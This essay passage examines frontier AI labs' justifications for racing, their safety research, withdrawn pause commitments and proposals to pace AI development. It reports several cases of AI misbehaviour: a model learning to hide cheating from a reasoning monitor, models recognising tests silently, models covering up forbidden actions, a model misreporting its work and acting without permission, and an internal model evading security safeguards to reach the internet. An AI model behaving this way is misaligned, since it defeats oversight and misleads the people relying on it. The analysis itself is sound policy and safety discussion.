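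The complaint about a treaty is also somewhat weaker now, because people in the labs have raised the subject. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. But these are requests rather than negotiations, and they came years after the race began.

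A bigger weakness is that the argument is about countries, and a lab is only one company. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be building AGI in the United States. To justify its existence by pointing to China, Anthropic would have to show that the United States would lose its lead without Anthropic, or that Anthropic makes the American effort safer. The second claim is the original counterfactual argument, with OpenAI and Google as the less careful rivals. The appeal to China is much stronger against a proposal that *every* American lab stop while Chinese labs continue.

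Even then, its supporters need to say what they fear from a Chinese victory. If they fear that AI will escape human control, an American system could escape too, and the question is again which builder is more careful. If they fear that an authoritarian government will use AI to entrench its power, technical care doesn't help, and staying ahead might be worth some extra risk of an accident. How much risk depends on how bad people think domination by such a government would be compared with extinction. Most would surely think extinction worse, because a bad government can fall.

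### If every lab reasons this way

Each lab can conclude that it should race because the others are racing, and all of them can end up in a race that none wanted. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. Likewise, AI may be safer if every lab slows down, but a lab that slows down alone may lose the race.

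For a lab that cares only about reducing the risk, though, the problem has a different structure. Here are invented estimates of the chance of catastrophe, as a careful lab might see them:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful lab holds back** | 5% | 20% |
| **Careful lab races** | 10% | 18% |

The careful lab should race if its rival races, because 18 percent is better than 20, but hold back if it knows the rival will hold back, because 5 percent is better than 10. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both labs want the same outcome but lack a good reason to trust each other. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if a lab wants profit or victory so much that it would race even against a rival that had stopped.

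A lab that relies on the argument that someone else would build AGI anyway should want a slowdown that every lab can verify, and should join one if it gets the chance.

Some philosophers think a lab should hold back even without an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, the copy will reason as you do, so if you confess, it almost certainly will too. According to some decision theories, you should therefore stay silent, even though you can't influence your copy, because you are in effect choosing for both of you. If the leaders of several labs think alike, the same reasoning might imply that each leader should follow the policy they want every lab to follow, which is not to race.

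Carlsmith replies that some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would pursue AGI whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic uses, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as also deciding theirs. If it held back on principle, it would be like a prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma who stays silent when the other will confess regardless.

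He doesn't name these competitors, and it is hard to tell who they are. Musk could be one, although he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. But he also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and later said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it, according to Mollman (2023) in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. Publicly supporting a slowdown carries little risk when nobody expects one. A company that vows to race regardless might also change its mind if it saw the leaders stop.

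Carlsmith's reply defeats the claim that Anthropic should act as though *everyone* would copy it, but it doesn't show that nobody would. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind reason much as Anthropic does, while the determined racers are two years behind and have a 30 percent risk. If the three leaders stopped and spent those two years on safety work that cut the remaining risk by a fifth each year, the racers' risk would fall to 19 percent, slightly worse than the 18 percent in the table for a race. If the racers were three years behind, their risk would fall to 15 percent, and stopping would be better. This assumes the racers would use the leaders' safety research, which a reckless company might not do.

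The leaders could also slow down until they were only just ahead of the racers. That would keep the most careless companies from winning and still use most of the lead for safety work. Carlsmith doesn't think that having reckless competitors excuses everything. He says there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and that he wishes he were more confident it would do so.

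## The argument that safety research needs frontier models

A lab that dropped out of the race would also lose access to the newest models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research on frontier systems was necessary, and gave this as a major reason it existed. By this argument, a careful lab can do good without winning the race or displacing anyone, as long as it learns things from powerful models that it couldn't learn from weaker ones.

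*Core views on AI safety* gives four reasons why small models aren't enough:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and researchers can make little progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles.
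- Safety methods may work differently as models grow, so researchers have to study how they change.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence, and researchers can get it only by using large models.

Anthropic admitted that this forces "a difficult trade-off". Safety research shouldn't speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems.

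A made-up example shows how close the trade-off can be. Suppose AGI is four years away and would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if it arrived today. Safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year without frontier models, and a quarter with them. After four years, the risk is 8.2 percent without frontier models and 6.3 percent with them. But if building those models brings AGI forward by a year, the risk is 8.4 percent, slightly higher than without them. In this example, building frontier models reduces the risk only if it brings AGI forward by less than about eleven months.

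The argument also depends on how abruptly models change. Anthropic wrote that large models differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. If every generation brings changes like that, studying this year's best model won't reveal much about next year's. If change is gradual, researchers should learn nearly as much from a model slightly behind the frontier as from the best one. Frontier access is most valuable somewhere in between, when researchers would draw the wrong conclusions from two-year-old models but not from current ones. That may well be the real situation, but it is a reason to stay near the frontier rather than to push it forward.

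Needing frontier models for safety research isn't a reason to sell them. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing anything to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. A lab that wanted only to study powerful models could keep them private if somebody paid for the research. Training now costs so much that the money has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers, so the scientific case for building frontier models has become hard to separate from the commercial one.

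### Easy, hard or impossible

Anthropic didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three scenarios and what it would do in each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The main dangers would then be misuse, lost jobs and shifts in international power. Anthropic's work would speed up the benefits of AI, and the company might turn to helping policymakers.

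In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but a big scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods to others. It thought safety research was likely to make the most difference in this scenario.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic promised to gather as much evidence as possible that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. If the problem was nearly hopeless, the world might instead halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

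Building frontier models looks sensible in all three scenarios, but it is more dangerous in the pessimistic one. It does little harm if safety is easy, helps if safety is hard and produces evidence if safety is impossible. In that last case, though, every new model also brings the world closer to a system that nobody can control, and competitors can learn from it how to build one.

Anthropic said that, until it had good evidence otherwise, it should act as though it "may" be in the pessimistic scenario. Because of the word "may", a company could argue that it only has to keep looking for evidence and be ready to stop developing very advanced AI. If it assumed it *was* in that scenario, it would have to stop.

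In 2023 Anthropic needed evidence to rule out the worst case, in which AI can't be built safely. Amodei later promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it was in that case, which requires evidence for the worst case instead of against it. The difference matters because, as Anthropic pointed out, the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist.

### Google DeepMind's deadline

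Google DeepMind's researchers also favor learning from current models, but they emphasize that time may be short. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are highly uncertain about timelines but think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up mainly of measures that engineers could quickly add to their existing training methods. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but doubt that those would be ready in time.

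Their plan has two lines of defense against an AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Developers first try to train the model to behave well, using other AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't assess alone. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. The plan covers AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, but leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

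The plan also assumes that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't cause huge jumps in ability. If that's right, developers can test their methods on each generation of models and find the flaws before the next generation arrives. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI automated AI research. AI might then have to do more of the safety work too.

An "anytime" plan is sensible for a safety team that doesn't set the company's schedule, because the team can add slower methods later if AGI takes longer than expected. But the company as a whole helps determine when AGI arrives. By helping to make 2030 a plausible date for AGI, it makes methods that need more time harder to use. The plan can guide the safety team's response to a short timeline, but it doesn't show that the company was right to help shorten it.

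### What frontier access has produced

Shah and colleagues warned that a model trained to satisfy a monitor might learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up. Google later trained a model in a similar way by accident and measured the result.

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of cheating. In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to cheating became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggested cheating became 26 percent more common. When the model cheated, it failed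 to mention this 11.2 percent of the time at the start of training and 36.4 percent of the time by the end.

If the number of cheating cases also rose by 26 percent, every 100 cases at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled while the model seemed to cheat less. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

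Google uses the result to explain why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. Every developer should know about it, but it is weaker evidence that safety researchers need the best models. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Researchers could probably repeat the experiment with open-weight models, since they would need only control over training and a model that can reason and cheat. Google's advantage was that it already had a run in which the mistake had happened.

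Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a better example of research that required a frontier lab. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state, into ordinary language. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together and score a description highly only if the second copy can recover the original numbers from it.

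Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only until the test is over. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Nobody without access to the model's internals could have found these cases before the release. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, a rival lab, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's earlier study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced his team's plans.

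Findings on the newest models have also confirmed that how well safety methods work can change with scale. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who had studied only older models might have remained too confident in monitoring a model's written reasoning.

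But the labs found both this weakness and the misbehavior they now investigate by building models that have them. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use, and Lindsey mentions hacking aimed at real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These cases are valuable evidence, but some are also harms that wouldn't have happened without the models.

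In 2023 Anthropic made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. It hoped that researchers might eventually check a model as programmers check code, and either find the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that there weren't any.

Lindsey's update moves the team away from that goal and towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult. Turning activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

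Access to frontier models has therefore helped researchers detect problems, but it has not yet let them guarantee safety, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says there is still no plan. Amodei's comparison of 2023's models to bacteria also suggests that the early scientific benefit was small, yet Anthropic was already saying that year that it needed frontier models for safety research. Both can be true if early access was useful mainly for keeping Anthropic at the frontier until models became worth studying. In that case, Anthropic accepted the downside of speeding up AI years before it could expect most of the scientific benefit.

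### When safety work improves the product

Anthropic sorts its research into three kinds. The first is capabilities research, which in 2023 it said it generally didn't publish, to avoid speeding up the field. The second, "alignment capabilities", develops new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. This is where safety work most often makes a product more valuable. The third, "alignment science", tests whether models are really safe.

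RLHF, the best-known example, makes models follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, which customers want as much as safety researchers do. Anthropic knew that people disputed whether RLHF was safety research and argued that it was. Later methods such as Constitutional AI built on RLHF. More honest models can also help with alignment research, and developers may invest more in safety if it also improves their products.

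In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen (2024) thinks these overlaps do more harm than good. Tools for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn those models into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for new capabilities. The careers organization 80,000 Hours disagreed in the discussion below the post. In an article that Ellen quotes, it had called the distinction between capabilities and safety research "extremely fuzzy" and said that people had a fairly poor record of predicting which research would help with safety. If so, neither labs nor their critics can be confident about whether the labs' safety work helps or harms.

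One way to judge a safety method is to ask whether a company that didn't care about catastrophe would have developed it anyway. Any company that wanted a pleasant chatbot had good reason to develop RLHF, so a safety-minded lab can take credit only for developing it sooner or making it better. A tool that detects when a model is processing a prompt as a likely test, even if its output doesn't show this, is harder to sell, so a careful lab probably adds more by building it. Profitable methods, however, have the advantage that careless rivals will adopt them without persuasion.

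### Could outsiders do it instead?

Even if safety research needs frontier models, it may not need another company that builds them. Existing labs could give outside researchers access.

Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote. It said it had to develop systems internally for interpretability and for experiments that retrain a model, because ordinary access, in which a customer sends questions to a model and receives answers, isn't enough. That is right about ordinary access, but a lab could let vetted outsiders examine a model's activations or retrain a copy on the lab's own computers. METR has already worked with Anthropic's private data, and Google's safety report has sections on independent outside testing for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

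Under such arrangements, a lab can refuse access or withdraw it after an embarrassing result. Researchers at a safety-minded lab may have more dependable access, although their employer can also redirect their work. A law guaranteeing access for outside researchers would deal with the problem without adding a competitor to the race.

Outsiders can also study open-weight models. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that Goodfire, an interpretability company that isn't a frontier lab, can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they run out of room, but Cammarata mainly blames ordinary design flaws and weak tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an old image-recognition network were easy to interpret,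 but with better designs and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether these techniques work on models with secret designs, but expects at least some of them to transfer. OpenAI evidently thinks Goodfire could be useful. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a partnership or acquisition, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

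Some of Anthropic's own safety research doesn't need a frontier model either. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model to study connections that are useless or harmful to its behavior and make networks harder to understand. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its processing, and they released the code with a demonstration on an open model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released their translation tool for popular open models, so outsiders can test and improve it.

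Most of the research that outsiders can't easily do concerns particular new models: auditing them before release, noticing that their reasoning has become harder to monitor, and investigating what they did wrong. Somebody has to do this work as long as labs keep building such models. But Opus 4.6 needed an audit because Anthropic was about to release it, so the audit can't also be the reason for building the model. To justify building it on scientific grounds, Anthropic would have to point to lessons that also apply to other, more dangerous systems. The discovery that models can recognize tests without saying so is probably one such lesson, although researchers might have learned it from a rival's model with enough access.

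### Recognizing the worst case

In 2023 Anthropic expected that, if its methods worked as it hoped, they would produce models that seemed safe even in very hard tests. It admitted that such results could mean either that safety was easy or that the model was dangerous and clever enough to pretend to be safe. It thought telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with other methods but "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

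Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is secretly dangerous. A safe model passes a behavioral test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that imitates a safe model passes 90 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to 9.5 percent. Suppose researchers instead use a tool that inspects the model's internals and flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones. If the tool doesn't flag the model, the chance of danger falls to 2.3 percent. If it does, the chance rises to 64 percent. A lab with such a tool could promise to stop if it flagged a model.

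Nobody knows the real error rates of audits for deception, because researchers have no superhuman deceptive models to test them on. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and see whether auditors find out why. In one such test, AI auditors with the tool built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did better than those without it. But a model that became deceptive on its own, and was more capable than its auditors, might be much harder to catch.

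Interpretability methods can also produce convincing but meaningless explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made so many comparisons that some matched by chance. Several popular interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random settings, which haven't learned anything. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against clear alternatives and state how uncertain they are. A lab that hopes to find its model safe has particular reason to do this.

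Anthropic has shown that it can set clear tests for other kinds of safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. By January 2027, an internal method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's public reward program on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system's results with those of people it had offered rewards for breaking its biological weapons safeguards.

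In November, however, Cheng pointed out that the roadmap had no goal for alignment. Such a goal is harder to write, because researchers can count jailbreaks but don't have an agreed measure of alignment. Still, Anthropic could hide deceptive behavior in a range of test models and have a separate team look for it. It could publish in advance what share the team must find before the company trains anything much more capable. Passing wouldn't prove that safety was possible, but Anthropic would have decided before seeing the result what to do if the team failed.

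Anthropic has dropped its original promise to pause, and without a test like this it can treat almost any result as a reason to continue. It can take a passed safety test as a sign that its methods are working, and a failed one as a sign that researchers need more time with frontier models to find out why.

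## When the labs have said they would stop

If a lab builds AGI only because its rivals would build it anyway, or only because it thinks AGI can be made safe, it should be able to say what would make it stop. Someone who drives to work only because there is no bus can say what bus service would make them stop driving. If that service starts running and they still drive, the lack of a bus wasn't the real reason.

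We can learn about a lab's reasons from its promise to stop only if the condition might really be met, outsiders could tell that it had been, and stopping would harm the lab's interests. A promise to stop if every government in the world signed a treaty within a week would be useless as a test, because the lab would never have to keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic both made promises that seemed to meet all three criteria, years before they expected to have to keep them.

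### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In late 2026, the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help is Anthropic. Whether OpenAI is obliged to help depends on how one interprets almost every word of the clause.

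The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned". The term presumably covers projects that also want AGI to benefit everyone, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they do. OpenAI could object that, under Altman's 2026 principles, it aims to put AI in as many hands as possible, and that it doesn't trust Anthropic to do the same. But the clause has to allow for some disagreement if it is to apply to anyone, because no other project agrees with OpenAI about everything.

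The "safety-conscious" condition is easier to meet. A project can be conscious of safety without having made AGI safe, which OpenAI hasn't done either. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for slower development in September, Altman agreed within hours. It would now be hard for Altman to argue that Anthropic doesn't care about safety.

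The main difficulty is the requirement that the other project be ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that compares models, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Public models are also an imperfect guide to which lab is ahead, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have more powerful models that they haven't released.

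So nobody can confidently say that Anthropic will get to AGI first. The clause would work well if one careful project were far ahead and everyone knew it. But OpenAI adopted it because it feared a race late in AGI development with no time for precautions. That danger is greatest when the race is close, which is also when the clause doesn't require OpenAI to do anything.

The two-year condition is closer to being met. Several lab leaders think there is at least a roughly even chance that someone will build AGI within two years or a little longer. But "success" could mean building AGI first or building it at all. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds AGI in the next two years, and three labs are equally likely to be first. Each lab then has about a 27 percent chance of being first, well short of even. If the other two labs are only a few months behind the first, though,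 each lab's chance of building AGI within the two years could easily be above 50 percent. All three, including OpenAI, would then meet the condition, and the clause wouldn't determine which lab should help which.

Even a clear trigger would leave open what OpenAI had to do. It could stop training new frontier models but keep selling its old ones, or it could close ChatGPT. It could lend Anthropic a few researchers or hand over its data centers. The Charter leaves these details to agreements with the other project, so OpenAI can't keep the promise unless its rival accepts the help.

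OpenAI isn't breaking the plain wording of its promise by competing with Anthropic. But it could show that it still takes the promise seriously by saying how big a rival's lead would have to be for it to step aside, and who would measure that lead.

### Whether the clause still stands

OpenAI may no longer consider itself bound by the clause. The principles Altman published in April 2026 leave it out. They include a broader expectation, quoted by Desmarais, that OpenAI will work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further". This is an improvement because it could apply even when no rival is ahead. But it doesn't specify what would trigger it, and OpenAI would help decide whether the problems were sufficiently solved.

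The Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and it may have some legal weight. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Before agreeing not to object, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office who called this "one of the key concessions". But the campaigners point out that the clause would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't.

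Suing OpenAI under the clause for failing to help Anthropic would be difficult, but OpenAI might get into trouble with two attorneys general if it formally abandoned the Charter.

The restructuring also created a way of stopping that is easier to use. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and regardless of which lab is ahead. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the directors sat on both that board and the non-profit's. The non-profit will also receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the non-profit a reason to favor speed.

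### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise was stricter than OpenAI's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would need strong protections against theft and misuse. If its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards, it would pause until the safeguards caught up. Because the condition concerned Anthropic's own models, it applied whether or not the company was ahead of its competitors.

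Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, after governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. If other companies didn't face the same limits, a pause might only let less careful companies take the lead.

Anthropic could have made that argument in 2023, when it made the promise. At the time, it could reasonably have hoped that its rivals would copy the policy and that governments would turn it into law, and by 2026 it could reasonably have given up on the law. But a promise to pause is valuable because it should hold even when the company would rather continue, and this one doesn't if Anthropic can withdraw it whenever pausing looks unwise.

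Version 3.1 of the policy contained narrower promises. Anthropic would delay if it had a clear lead, or if its own safety measures fell short while all its equally capable rivals had good ones. Neither promise seems to require a delay in late 2026, because OpenAI's best public model is level with Anthropic's and there is no strong evidence that every such rival has good safety measures.

OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that had a clear lead, and Anthropic promised to slow down if it had a clear lead itself. These promises would complement each other if one company were far ahead. Because the two are level, both can keep racing without breaking their promises. The original promise to pause was the only one that could have stopped a lab when none was ahead.

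In February Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause, and in April OpenAI left out its clause about stopping. By then AGI had begun to look close. Critics can fairly suspect that labs promise to stop while stopping seems far off and reconsider as it gets nearer. A kinder explanation is that companies discover a rule's faults only when it is about to apply to them. But a company that still meant to stop if necessary would presumably replace a faulty rule with one that could make it stop under present conditions.

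### Delays the labs have chosen

A lab may also hold back when no promise requires it to. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) described this as a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model for safety reasons. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

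OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a better model in such a close race. But an assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have made the same decision. The setback was also brief. OpenAI turned to improving the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

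OpenAI had also come closer to stopping in September, when it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Withholding a release prevents customers from misusing a model but does little about a model that is dangerous inside the lab, where employees may already be using it to write code and help build the next one. Delaying training at least postpones a more powerful model that might also escape its safeguards.

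Anthropic's delay in November was different because, according to Amodei, no incident had caused it. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Constantin reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Reassigning these people may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay, since they would otherwise have been making Anthropic's models more capable.

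Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait is an experiment, and the company may lengthen it.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's newly public shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). One morning's share price is poor evidence, especially when the stock had been volatile, but the price would probably have fallen if investors had expected serious commercial damage.

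### Asking for everyone to slow down

If one lab can't achieve much by stopping, it can ask for rules that would slow all of them. In June 2026 Anthropic argued against pausing alone and called for a coordinated way to pause. In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, lab employees asked for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need these tools before they could enforce any agreement to slow down.

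The chief executives of the four biggest labs followed on September 12, all endorsing a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei proposed three steps that day. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access employees have, as some bank supervisors do at banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

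Anthropic committed to only the first step, and has since begun working with METR's evaluators. This is a sensible place to start, because a lab can't safely slow down in return for its rivals' promises unless someone can check that the rivals are keeping them. But evaluation alone doesn't slow AI development, and Amodei specified that "pacing" doesn't mean halting the training of models.

On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they agreed to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen note that by the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

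Amodei then published a more detailed plan for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models, and evaluators inside the labs would become compulsory. The government could block any training, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

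Amodei also wanted a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, and a government agency could extend the wait. Labs have long used AI for small jobs such as writing code to filter data. Amodei is worried about what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

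On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that superintelligence should have limits. The limits would depend on how far AI surpassed people, and could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future.

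The essay proposes limiting how much smarter than people an AI may be. This is a more ambitious stopping condition than the clause in the Charter. It doesn't contradict the plan to keep building, because OpenAI can continue while intending to stop at the limit. But the essay doesn't give a number. Unless OpenAI says how much smarter an AI may be and how to measure this, it can always say that it hasn't reached the limit.

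### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these measures would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, which he calls generous. These are the median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
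|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining is longer than the 14-day wait but achieves much less. Using his model, Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that delaying one training run matters less than limiting how quickly each new model can speed up research.

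On these estimates, Amodei's proposed wait would add two to five months, well short of the extra year or two that he thought in September could greatly reduce the risk. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year (an invented rate), two months of it removes less than 4 percent. He also proposes other measures, and an agency could lengthen the wait, so his whole plan might add more time.

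Lifland wants to go much further. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

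Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Much of the disagreement over a pause is about how hard alignment is. If one or two years of careful work is enough, a modest domestic slowdown might almost be sufficient, and a pause would give up some of AI's benefits for little gain. If alignment takes ten years, a 90-day wait would hardly help. Amodei's plan would be easier to defend if he said how much time he thinks the labs need and how much of it his proposals would provide.

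Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, dislikes pauses too, because the world might resume development in a worse position. He prefers adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle, but complained in mid-November that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Amodei's waiting period partly addresses this complaint because it has a set length and applies to a specific activity. It would still need a test for which models have "significantly greater capabilities", or a lab might avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements.

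### What the critics say

Landymore (2026) put the simplest objection sarcastically in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*: "If only there was someone who could do something ..." Altman could reply that he controls only OpenAI, and that other labs would carry on if it stopped. But he could slow OpenAI down somewhat without anyone's permission.

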